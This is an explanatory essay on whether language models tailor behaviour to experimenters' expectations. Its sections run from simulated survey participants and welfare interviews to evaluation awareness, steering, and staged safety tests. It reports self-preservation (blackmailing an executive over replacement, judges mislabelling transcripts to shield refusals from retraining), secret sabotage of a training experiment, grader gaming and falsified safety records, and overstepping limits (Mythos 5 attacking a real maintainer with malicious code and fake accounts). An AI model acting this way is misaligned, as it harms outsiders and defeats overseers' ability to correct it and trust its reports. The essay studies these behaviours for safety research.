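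Suppose ordinary shops sell a jar of coffee for $4, upmarket shops sell it for $6, and half the customers in each buy it. A model given only the $6 price may predict, as if for an upmarket shop, that half would buy. But if an ordinary shop raised its price to $6, perhaps only a fifth of its customers would buy. In the notation of causal inference, the researcher wants P(buy | do(price = $6)), the chance of a purchase when someone sets the price to $6, but the model may give P(buy | price = $6), the chance of a purchase when the price is observed to be $6. Gui and Toubia point out that no model, however good, can give the correct answer to both questions if the researcher uses the same prompt for both.

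Adding details to the prompt helps only up to a point. Giving the simulated shoppers details such as age and income improved the results. But when Gui and Toubia stated a fixed price for a rival to Coca-Cola in the prompt, the shoppers always bought Coke if it cost the same or less and never if it cost more. Real shoppers often don't notice the rival's price, but mentioning it made the simulated shoppers base their choice on it.

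Gui and Toubia therefore described the experiment's design in the prompt. They told the model that the price was drawn at random from a stated range, and that the customer saw only one price and did not know how it was set. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in the predicted share of buyers fell from 53 percentage points to 40. Errors also fell for every other GPT model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%.

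An error of 40 points is still very large, and training on real answers helped far more. After Gui and Toubia trained GPT-4o mini on the survey results for some kinds of product, its error on other kinds was 13 points with blind prompts and 11 with prompts that explained the design. Explaining the design mattered more when the training data also included irrelevant Amazon purchase records, where the error was 23 points with blind prompts throughout and 12 with prompts that explained the design.

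The two original prompts gave the model different roles, which may account for some of the gain. The blind prompt told it to be a customer, while the other told it to be an expert in predicting customers. The correct answer was also the textbook one, that people buy less at higher prices, so a model could have become more accurate just by guessing that the study was about price sensitivity and supplying the expected result. A better test would use a case in which people do not behave as theory predicts.

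Such cases are a problem for studies that use models as simulated participants. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison with 156 published experiments, in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But they also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If both figures held for one model, a significant result from it would be almost no evidence about whether people show the effect.

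Models acting as good subjects would produce this pattern, but so would models whose answers barely vary. Bose found that repeated answers from one model vary much less than answers from different people. When answers vary so little, even a trivial difference between two groups can be statistically significant.

Whether to blind a model depends on what the researcher wants to learn. If the aim is to predict how people would behave, the prompt needs to specify what the experimenter fixed and what was left to chance. It does not need to mention which result the researcher hopes for, and Gui and Toubia's prompt did not. If the aim is to study how the model itself behaves, blinding keeps its usual purpose. Telling gpt-oss-120B that it was in a conformity experiment raised its conformity from 0% to 83%, and the higher figure neither reflects the model's ordinary behaviour nor gives a good estimate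 of human conformity.

Blinding a model is harder than blinding a person, since a model may recognise a well-known questionnaire from a few items. Salecha and colleagues found about as much bias when they paraphrased the questions as with the original wording.

Researchers who need reliable conclusions about people can also use human data to correct the model's errors. If a model's simulated answers for 200 real participants overstate an effect by 10 points compared with their own answers, a researcher can subtract about 10 points from the model's estimate for thousands of simulated participants. Hullman and colleagues favour this kind of correction, which works even if nobody knows why the model is wrong. The real participants must be representative of the people the researcher wants to study.

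### When the questions are about the model's own experience

Researchers also interview models about what they feel or want. There is no agreed way to check the answers, so little keeps a model from giving the answer the interviewer seems to expect.

Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems might have welfare or moral status, interviewed Claude Opus 4 before its release in May 2025. According to the model's system card, the report Anthropic published with it, Claude was uncertain by default whether it was conscious. Simple changes to the prompt could lead it to declare "I am a person" or to describe itself as a pattern-matching system and largely dismiss the idea that it had any welfare. Its requests also changed with the interviewer's apparent interest. When Eleos asked whether it consented to being deployed and mentioned AI welfare, Claude asked for welfare testing and a way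 to opt out. With a more general prompt, it asked for transparency towards users and better accuracy.

A year later, Anthropic tested this more systematically on Claude Mythos Preview. Another Claude model interviewed it about 17 aspects of its situation, such as its lack of long-term memory. In some interviews, the interviewer had instructions to lead it towards positive answers, and in others towards negative ones. This is the closest anyone has come to testing how expectations in both directions affect a model's reports about itself. Mythos Preview was somewhat swayed, but it usually kept its main position and objected when an interviewer seemed too biased. Earlier models were more easily led. Eleos conducted 259 interviews of its own and also found Mythos Preview much less suggestible than Opus 4.

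An interviewer who leads a model through a long conversation may give it arguments as well as hints. Another of Anthropic's tests used a cleaner cue, a single sentence. Models had to choose between a change that would benefit them, such as a say in their own training, and a small benefit to a user, such as saving a few hours. Anthropic asked the question plainly, then with an opening line saying it came from its model welfare team, and then with a note that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare.

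| Chose the change that would benefit the model | Plain question | From the welfare team | With the note about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59% | 83% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 80% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 45% | 57% |

(The system card gives both 83% and 91% for Mythos Preview with the welfare team's line. The order shown here matches the other models.)

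The welfare team's line contains no argument and no information about either option, yet it raised the figure for Mythos Preview by 24 points. A model trying to give the answer the asker wants would behave this way. Mythos Preview could also have reasonably read the line as a hint to consider its own interests. But even with the line, it chose its own benefit only 12% of the time when the alternative was to spare a user a minor harm.

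Models can also pick up expectations from a tool's description, without an interviewer. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), models reported finding a task less unpleasant when they had a tool that was described as providing relief, although the tool changed nothing about the task. The paper treats this as a form of sycophancy. The result is at least as close to a placebo effect, in which people feel better because they believe a treatment works. A model might also have taken the description as evidence about its own state.

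Suggestion does not explain every report of experience by a model. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), GPT, Claude and Gemini models claimed experiences when prompts kept them attending to their own processing, but not when prompts merely exposed them to ideas about consciousness. Mentioning the topic was therefore not enough, though telling a model to attend to itself may be a stronger hint that there is something to find.

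Some shifts in models' answers may have nothing to do with an interviewer's expectations. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites research in which models' answers to a welfare questionnaire changed when the questions were reworded but kept the same meaning. To show that a model is following an interviewer, a study must find that the model's answers move in the direction of the hint, and by more than they move under neutral rewording.

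A model that is less influenced by an interviewer's expectations does not necessarily give truer reports about itself. Eleos found that Mythos Preview's statements about itself closely matched the section on Claude's nature in the constitution, a document Anthropic uses in training to describe the character it wants Claude to have. Training may have taught the model to match its developer's expectations instead of the interviewer's. In 83% of its interviews, Mythos Preview called its own reports unreliable because they came from its training.

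Other research has tested whether models can observe their internal states at all. Researchers add the pattern of activity for a concept to a model's internal activity and ask the model whether it detects anything. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of these experiments, repeated them on many models, and concluded that the results were messy and that other factors explained much of what had looked like introspection.

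## Evidence from reasoning traces and internal activations

Besides asking models about themselves, researchers can read the reasoning trace, the text a model writes before it answers, and measure the activity inside its network. Both may help show whether agreeing with a user and confirming an experimenter's hypothesis have the same cause, which behaviour alone can't show.

### What models write before they answer

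A 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, compared versions of o3 from early and late in reinforcement learning on capability tasks, before any safety training. Both versions took tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Mentions of being in such a test appeared in the reasoning traces of 2% of the early version's runs and 20.6% of the late version's, although the training had included no tests of this kind.

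In a later post on OpenAI's research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked more closely at these traces. On hard engineering tasks, alignment tests never came up in either version's traces. But a broader kind of reasoning, about how a task is scored or monitored, became more common on both kinds of test. The late version's traces included speculation about hidden tests, and it searched its files for a grading program more often. Longer traces don't explain the increase, because in one test the reasoning about scoring became more common while trace length stayed about the same.

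These findings favour the grader account, because guessing at the score increased during training on scored tasks. But the published figures don't cover talk about pleasing the user, which may have increased too. Guessing at the score also didn't always change the model's behaviour. In a test where o3 could give a safety board false copies of its survey answers, the late version considered many more possible rewards than the early one but misbehaved about as often.

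What counts as reasoning "outside" the task is also disputed. In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, nostalgebraist objects that any capable model will consider where its input came from, so the answer depends on what the test's designer had in mind. Schoen accepts that the concept is loose, but points to traces that express concern about monitoring when the task never mentioned it.

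### Why a trace can mislead

A reasoning trace can leave out the reason for an action. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, two versions of o3 discussed the grader in their reasoning in 30 to 32% of runs but took actions aimed at satisfying it in 39 to 42%. Other traces are so convoluted that Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell why the model acted as it did.

Later training can also stop a model from writing about the grader while it still guesses what the grader wants. In a test where o3 could falsify safety records, the late version reasoned about scoring or monitoring in 54.9% of runs and misbehaved in 95.2%. In the released model, those figures were 2.7% and 0.7%. The released model may have learned to be honest for better reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its guesses about the grader. The same doubt applies to newer models. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo found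 that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment tests in 16% of runs, down from 43% in a version of GPT-5.5.

To avoid relying on traces, Højmark and colleagues again used their invented documents on versions of o3. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it needed to finish a coding task. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

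This is stronger evidence than the traces, because the researchers changed what the model had learned about the grader and the model's behaviour changed as a result. However, the grader sets the model's reward, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would do the same for a researcher who merely hopes for a result.

### How to find and change a direction

A model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every word or piece of a word as a list of thousands of numbers, its activations. Researchers can look for a pattern in these numbers that goes with a behaviour. The simplest method is to collect examples with and without the behaviour, average the activations in each group, and subtract:

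w = average activations with the behaviour − average activations without it

The result, w, is a direction. Suppose a model had only two numbers at each layer, and they averaged (5, 2) when it agreed with the user and (1, 2) when it disagreed. The direction for agreement would be (5, 2) − (1, 2) = (4, 0).

Researchers can then steer the model by changing its activations while it writes. They add a multiple of w to strengthen the behaviour. For example, adding half of (4, 0) to the activations (3, 2) gives (5, 2), the average for agreement. They weaken the behaviour by subtracting a multiple of w or by removing the part of the activations that lies along w. Removing that part would turn (3, 2) into (0, 2).

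A direction in a model's activations that only distinguishes two groups of examples may reflect something incidental, such as the length of the replies. There is much better evidence that the model uses the direction if changing the activations along it changes the behaviour. Højmark and colleagues describe evidence from Anthropic based on activations. A detector that reads activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training runs of Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the trace mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward, so the representation was helping it score well.

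### Turning evaluation awareness up and down

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (later retitled *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*), steered evaluation awareness in three open models. They wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests, with one version in each pair naming a plausible website or organisation and the other an obviously fictitious one. A judge model marked the passages in each trace that expressed suspicion of a test. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise those passages from the activations, with 93 to 95% accuracy.

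The researchers used the classifier's direction to edit the models' weights. In QwQ, one edit reduced the share of traces showing evaluation awareness from 17.7% to 0.8%, and another raised it to 57.9%. The researchers then asked the models to do harmful things with a simple tool, such as forging a transcript from a real university.

| Harmful requests naming a real institution that the model carried out | Unmodified | Less awareness | More awareness |
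|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3 | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Distill-Qwen | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

QwQ and Distill-Qwen carried out more harmful requests when the edit made them more aware of a test. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that the models may have been trying to please the examiner, or may have assumed that nothing real was at stake. Qwen3 complied twice as often when the edit made it less aware, possibly because suspecting a test had made it more likely to refuse. But the edits to reduce awareness could be up to five times as strong as the edits to increase it, so some of that change may be a side effect of the stronger edits.

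These requests give few clues about whether the tester wants a refusal or a successful demonstration. The experiment therefore shows that evaluation awareness can affect behaviour, but not that models use it to confirm the tester's hypothesis.

### Are agreement and praise separate inside the model?

Researchers need to know whether sycophancy has a single cause before looking for one it shares with hypothesis confirmation. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compares three behaviours. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's false claim, such as that 18 minus 12 is 5, even though it can give the right answer. In genuine agreement, it repeats a true claim. In sycophantic praise, it flatters the user, whether or not the claim is true.

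They found a direction for each behaviour and measured how similar the directions were, on a scale where 1 means two directions are the same and 0 means they are unrelated. In the early layers of a Qwen model, the similarity between sycophantic and genuine agreement was about 0.99. It fell to 0.07 by the 25th layer, then rose somewhat in later layers. The direction for praise was nearly unrelated to both throughout.

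Steering also affected the behaviours separately. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed how often the Qwen model agreed with false claims by an average of 17 percentage points, and the other two behaviours by at most about 1 point. The model kept agreeing with true claims, which suggests the direction did not just make it say false things. Steering was less precise on harder questions about common misconceptions, but it still changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as anything else.

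Vennemeyer and colleagues repeated the steering in longer conversations, where users implied a false belief instead of stating it. The model gave in about a quarter of a turn earlier. But the researchers derived a new direction from those conversations, so the result doesn't show that models use the same direction for stated and implied beliefs.

Other researchers have had less success in separating the two kinds of agreement. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a direction meant to capture sycophancy captured agreement in general. The model agreed sycophantically 93% of the time when the prompt was casual but only 5% of the time when it was neutral. Subtracting the direction under the neutral prompt reduced the model's agreement with correct statements by 30%. The same could happen with a research questionnaire, which is usually closer to the neutral prompt.

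*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found no direction that could reliably control whether two small models backed down. It also cites research that found distinct directions for agreeing with factual errors and for agreeing with opinions. A model may therefore have several kinds of agreement, any one of which could carry over to experimenters.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compared activation directions for backing down when a user objects. The most effective direction came from a model that had learned from example conversations but had not yet been through preference optimization. Preference optimization may therefore strengthen a tendency that the model already represents.

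### A test for a shared cause

Researchers could test the approval account by steering the model's activations to suppress agreement with users. If the account is right, the model should also confirm fewer hypotheses.

Researchers would first find a direction for sycophantic agreement in the model's activations, using ordinary conversations unrelated to research. They would then check that removing this direction makes the model agree less with users' false claims without affecting genuine agreement or the ability to follow instructions.

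They would then give the model a new hypothesis and its opposite in separate chats. For example, they might tell it in one chat that they expect a ten-minute wait to feel longer in a red room, and in another that they expect it to feel shorter. Suppose the model answers 14 minutes in the first chat and 10 in the second. The 4-minute gap measures how much it follows the experimenter's expectation. If removing the direction reduces the gap to 1 minute, agreement with users and confirmation of the hypothesis probably share a cause.

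The researchers would also need to remove a random direction for comparison, because steering can change behaviour just by disturbing the model. A reader who followed up one steering experiment added and subtracted a random direction the same size as the real one. The model leaked confidential information in 48% of runs in one case and 94% in the other.

Even a clear fall in the gap would have more than one possible explanation. In Rosnow and Rosenthal's chain, a subject must first notice what the experimenter expects, and a model must likewise infer what a user believes before it can agree. Removing the direction might stop the model from inferring either one. Researchers could check this by asking the model what result the experimenter expects. If it still answers correctly but no longer confirms the hypothesis, the direction probably affects something closer to a motive. The direction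 might also represent a general tendency to act on whatever the prompt suggests, as the instruction account would predict.

If the gap did not fall, that would count against the approval account only if the same steering had clearly reduced agreement with users. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tried to steer 50 behaviours and found that a direction can distinguish examples well and still fail to control the behaviour. The model might also reach the same answer in other ways. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reduced sycophancy with directions for personas that were originally unrelated to it. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* reports that sceptical personas achieved 68 to 98% of the reduction from a direction designed to reduce sycophancy.

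### The nearest results

No one appears to have published this test. In the closest study, *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), Baek, Li and colleagues argue that models may misbehave in safety tests to give researchers the interesting results they seem to want.

Baek and colleagues treated a model's ability to tell text in the style of an AI researcher from text in the style of an ordinary user as a measure of evaluation awareness. They then steered the open model gpt-oss-20b with two sets of directions. One set, which they called sycophantic, related to what evaluators want and how they will rate an answer. The other related to scheming, such as the risk of getting caught. Both sets increased evaluation awareness by similar amounts.

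The "sycophantic" directions, though, represent concern about ratings rather than agreement with users. That concern fits the grader account at least as well as the approval account, and it also resembles that of Rosenberg's apprehensive subject. Baek and colleagues strengthened these directions but didn't try to suppress them, and they measured whether the model recognised a researcher's style, not whether it confirmed the researcher's hypothesis.

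In a more relevant experiment, they trained four models on examples of agreeing with users. All four became better at recognising the researcher's style, though one model's improvement could be due to chance. Learning to agree with users may therefore make models more sensitive to who is asking, which would help with a good subject's first step, noticing. It is still unknown whether the models would then use what they noticed to help the researcher.

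*Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* hints that the approval and grader accounts describe different tendencies. The researchers found a direction in a Qwen model that distinguishes prompts promising a check by a program from those promising evaluation by a person. Steering towards the person made the model more sycophantic on three tests, and steering towards the program made it less sycophantic or had no effect. The researchers are less confident in these results than in their others.

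The model's agreement depended heavily on whether the prompt described the grader as a person or a program, which suggests that agreement was not just a way to score well with any grader. However, the prompts also differed in the grading criteria. The program would check the answer for correctness, while the person would judge it more broadly. The model may have agreed more under the person prompts because the described criteria gave credit for more than correctness, regardless of who the grader was.

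## Whether safety tests elicit the behaviour their designers expect

Many safety tests place a model in an invented situation where it could lie, blackmail someone or sabotage a project, and measure how often it does. The situation can suggest that the test's designer expects misconduct, while the model's training suggests that its developer wants good conduct. A model that resembled Orne's good subject would then misbehave, and one that resembled Rosenberg's apprehensive subject would behave well.

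The approval account is compatible with both, because a staged test involves several people who want different things. Suppose a researcher writes a story in which a company's AI assistant could forge a record to hide a mistake. The manager in the story wants honest records, and the developer trained the model to be honest. The researcher may hope for a forgery, which would make a more striking paper, or hope that the model passes. The approval account predicts a forgery only if the model responds to the researcher instead of the manager, infers that the researcher hopes for a forgery, and has not learned from its safety training to refuse anyway. Otherwise it predicts an honest record.

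A high rate of misconduct in a safety test is therefore weak evidence for the approval account, and a low rate is weak evidence against it. The script account more clearly predicts misconduct when the plot is familiar. The grader account predicts good conduct in an obvious safety test, but in a test of skill it predicts whatever conduct gets the task done.

### Acting out a plot

Some critics think that models misbehave in these tests because the researchers' scenarios effectively prompt them to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped to show that a chimpanzee named Nim could use sign language, but when he reviewed recordings of the sessions, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it. The trainer of Clever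 Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, had also unknowingly given away the answers.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar prompting in safety research. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 tricked a TaskRabbit worker into solving a CAPTCHA, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and used the site on the model's behalf, and the prompts are not public. In another study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics and reported that it could hide its abilities. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the model may just have followed the instruction.

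They also criticise a 2025 study in which Anthropic gave 16 models access to a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it later that day and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Llama 4 Maverick never did, but a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%.

The experimenters had tried to make blackmail look like the only option. The emails implied that colleagues had failed to change the executive's mind, that the chief executive could not be reached, and that any successor would make the same decision. In conclusions that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, the experimenters acknowledge a possible "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the playwright's rule that a gun on stage in the first act must go off later.

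The study included a control condition in which the model faced neither replacement nor a conflict between its goal and the company's, and no model misbehaved in it. But removing the threat also removed the story built around it, so the control can't show whether the models responded to the threat itself or to the kind of story it belongs in.

Some safety tests tell a model both to finish a task and to shut down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest recreating this kind of conflict with harmless content. A model told to recommend one dessert, and then told that another is better, might also waver between its instructions. If it did so as often as in the shutdown test, that test would mostly be measuring how models handle contradictory instructions. The result would be less sinister but not harmless, because developers want an order to shut down to take priority.

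They also compare a model with an actor who can convincingly play a gangster. The character's behaviour on stage is weak evidence of what the actor believes or would do at home.

### The experimenters' replies

The experimenters accept much of this criticism. Anthropic reported that it had seen no such behaviour in real use, and described the scenarios as a search for situations where safety training fails. Replying to critics online, one of the experimenters agreed that models probably blackmail in these scenarios largely because the text seems to be leading up to it, and that they may often take the scenario for fiction. But Anthropic trains its models not to blackmail people even in unrealistic situations, so in the experimenter's view any scenario in which they do shows that the training failed.

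This is a good defence of the limited claim that such scenes exist, but it doesn't show how often models would blackmail anyone or whether they want to survive. Another critic objected less that the scenario was unrealistic than that there was no real situation it could represent. Without one, it is hard to say what harm would follow, or even whether the same behaviour would be wrong.

Later tests try to meet some of these objections. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a company publishes a misleading safety result and a model might leak the truth. Another model, the auditor, played the human colleagues and had instructions never to suggest going outside the company. Claude Opus 4.5 did not leak anything itself in 20 runs. It had done so more often in earlier versions, where one of the colleagues played a more active part,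 so the rate depended on how the researchers wrote the colleagues.

### When the model thinks the situation is real

Anthropic told Claude to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. Claude misbehaved less when it said it was in a test, and Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more when it said the situation was real. If models misbehaved because they were playing along with a story, they might be expected to misbehave more when they recognised it as one. The results therefore look more like the behaviour of an apprehensive subject than a good one.

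This comparison has two weaknesses. The model's own statements determined which group each run fell into, so whatever led it to call a run real may also have led it to blackmail. And a model fully playing a character would also say that the situation is real, so its saying so can't show whether it takes the story for fiction.

Changing the model's internal activity avoids the sorting problem. Lynch and colleagues report that suppressing the internal signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its blackmail rate in the original scenario from 0% to about 7%. Recognising the test had apparently prevented some blackmail. But 7% is far below Claude Opus 4's 96%, so test recognition explains only a small part of the newer model's better behaviour, unless the suppression missed much of the awareness.

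Models don't always behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Lynch and colleagues also put 12 models in a fictional AI laboratory that was about to run a training experiment. In the scenario's messages, the model had already objected to the experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged it in 11 of 20 runs, including 7 of the 12 runs (58%) in which it said it suspected a test and 4 of the other 8 (50%). These are too few runs to show a real difference.

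Gemini 3.1 Pro also suspected a test more often than any other model, and only one other model secretly sabotaged the experiment, in a single run. This pattern is consistent with Gemini acting as a good subject, or playing the objector described in the messages. But the other models read much the same messages, and most of those that interfered with the experiment told the team, so the story may have encouraged resistance but didn't require models to hide it.

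### Removing suggestive phrases

A more direct test of the critics' case is to delete the phrases that seem to invite misconduct and run the scenario again. An automated investigation did this for the blackmail scenario with GPT-4.1, which blackmailed in about 70% of runs with the original prompt. Removing a sentence that described working independently of the user as a strength did not reduce blackmail, and neither did removing all the similar encouragement.

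But the deletions may have changed the form of the blackmail. In a sample of 25, the share of explicit threats fell from 80% to 56%. A follow-up found that small changes to the prompt made the model more indirect, for instance by getting an ally to apply the pressure. The test's scoring program missed such cases because it counted blackmail only when the model itself sent the threat to the victim. A researcher who relied on that program could have wrongly concluded that the deleted phrase had caused the blackmail.

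Another phrase in the prompt, which told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, seems to matter much more. One critic kept this phrase but rewrote the scenario for Claude Opus 4 to make the company more professional and the replacement more ordinary. The model blackmailed in only 1 of 30 runs, though in about half of the runs it tried to prevent its replacement in other ways, such as leaking the affair or inventing technical problems. The critic at first found this more alarming than the original study. When the critic removed the phrase, the results changed drastically, which suggests that much of the concern with self-preservation came from the prompt.

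These experiments were small and informal, but Lynch and colleagues ran a more controlled one on models as judges. Each judge read transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused to help with surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems, and labelled whether Claude had followed its instructions. The correct label was always "non-compliant". The standard prompt added that the developer would use transcripts with this label to train future models not to behave that way. The reversed prompt said this about transcripts labelled "compliant" instead, and a third prompt left the sentence out.

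Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time with the standard prompt, 28% without the sentence about training and 17% with the reversed prompt. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 74% of the time with the standard prompt and 3% with the reversed one. The judges mislabelled most when a false label would protect the refusals. The reversed prompt also had an ominous sentence about training, so such a sentence does not seem to be enough to make a judge misbehave.

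A model acting out a story would also need a reason to lie, so the experiment doesn't completely rule out acting. But the same prompt had much less effect on other developers' models. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label 11% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1%, so the cue affected mainly models trained to value the refusals in question. (Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts on topics that Claude models care about, so the comparison doesn't show that the other models are more honest in general.)

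### Bias on the experimenter's side

Experimenter expectancy can also affect safety tests. Lynch and colleagues wrote scenarios, ran them on certain models and revised them until something striking happened. They warn that the rates can't be used to rank models, because a model with a low rate might have shown the behaviour in a version they didn't try. Their method resembles searching for significant results, except that they describe the search openly.

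The auditor model that runs a test can also bias how researchers interpret it. In one experiment, auditors ran a scenario and then labelled what the other model had done. When an accurate label would have meant training away a refusal, Claude Opus 4.6 mislabelled the behaviour in all 10 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7 and GPT-5.4 in none. When the consequence was reversed, none of the three made a mistake in 30 runs.

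### An attack that nobody staged

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 misbehaved in a test that was not designed to detect misconduct. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where Summerfield and colleagues worked, was measuring how well models could break into computer systems. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

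The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and its usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that it took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. Nothing in the task suggested that the testers hoped for an attack on outsiders, but during the attack the model described its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

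To test whether this belief explained the attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident without access to the real internet. Models on long tasks periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before a key step in the attack and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. For each number of clarifications they tried, they let the model continue from the edited summary 25 times.

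Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. The researchers counted preparing a further attack as continuing. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. But when they stopped to ask the model directly, it said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, once it had about four clarifications.

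Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three models, all of them Claude. A safety test that asks models what they would do, or what would be wrong, could therefore get the expected answer from a model that acts differently when carrying out a task.

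Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file showing that the project used Claude as a coding assistant, although human programmers commonly use one too. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. The model gave more of these arguments as the attack went on, although its observations mostly suggested that the maintainer was real.

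### What is left of the acting explanation

These replays are strong evidence against one version of the acting explanation, in which the model attacks because it believes the victim is fictional and would stop if it learned the victim was real. Mythos 5 could say that the victim was real and attack anyway. Doubts about the replay itself are unlikely to explain this, since the model considered in only 9% of runs whether its tools' responses were simulated.

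The replays don't rule out another version of the explanation. The edited summary still described a half-finished attack and listed its next steps. A model that continues a text in whatever direction it is going might therefore continue the attack even if the text says that the victim is real, since characters in a crime novel also treat its victims as real.

A second experiment makes this version less convincing. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts, and measured how often models then attacked someone outside the challenge.

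| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given for not doing so in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
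| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The researchers designed these challenges to measure such attacks, so they may have made outside targets easy to notice. But Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test. If it didn't suspect that anyone had a hypothesis about misconduct, it is very unlikely that it was trying to confirm one.

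The grader account fits Mythos 5 better, because a hacking challenge rewards finding the hidden data. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. They call this motivated reasoning and acknowledge that their evidence that it comes from training is indirect. The explicit ban also worked much better than the facts did, which suggests that the model was more likely to follow an instruction than to infer one from the evidence.

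GPT-6 Astra is more likely to have been acting. It stated in 89% of runs that its tools' responses were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought nothing was at stake. Even if so, attacking outsiders broke the rules of the exercise.

Later Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. They may have learned to respect outsiders, or they may behave like apprehensive subjects who know when someone is judging them. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell which. GPT-5.5 never attacked, but that isn't very reassuring either, since its usual reason for holding back was that the attack looked impractical.

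### When real users give the same cues

A cued model misbehaves only because something in the prompt suggests that misconduct comes next, while an uncued model needs just a reason and an opportunity. Researchers can tell the two apart only by removing the suggestion and keeping the reason and the opportunity. This is difficult in the blackmail scenario, where the planned replacement both gives the model a reason to act and suggests that misconduct will follow.

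Outside tests, an agent may meet similar cues by accident. Lynch and colleagues describe a real case in which a software maintainer rejected an autonomous agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to get the decision reversed. Nobody had staged the conflict, but it resembled a familiar story about a rejected contributor with a grievance, so the agent may have been acting out that story and still have harmed someone.

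Models can also be wrong about whether their surroundings are simulated. The comparison with an actor fails here, because an actor normally knows where the stage ends. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that its surroundings were real.

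A model can also mistake ordinary work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found signs in 0.76% of its internal traffic that a model thought it was in a simulation. They recommend treating misconduct in a test as evidence of a problem even when the model says the situation is simulated.

How much a cued result matters depends on how often the cue occurs:

misconduct in use = (share of tasks with the cue × rate with the cue) + (share without it × rate without it)

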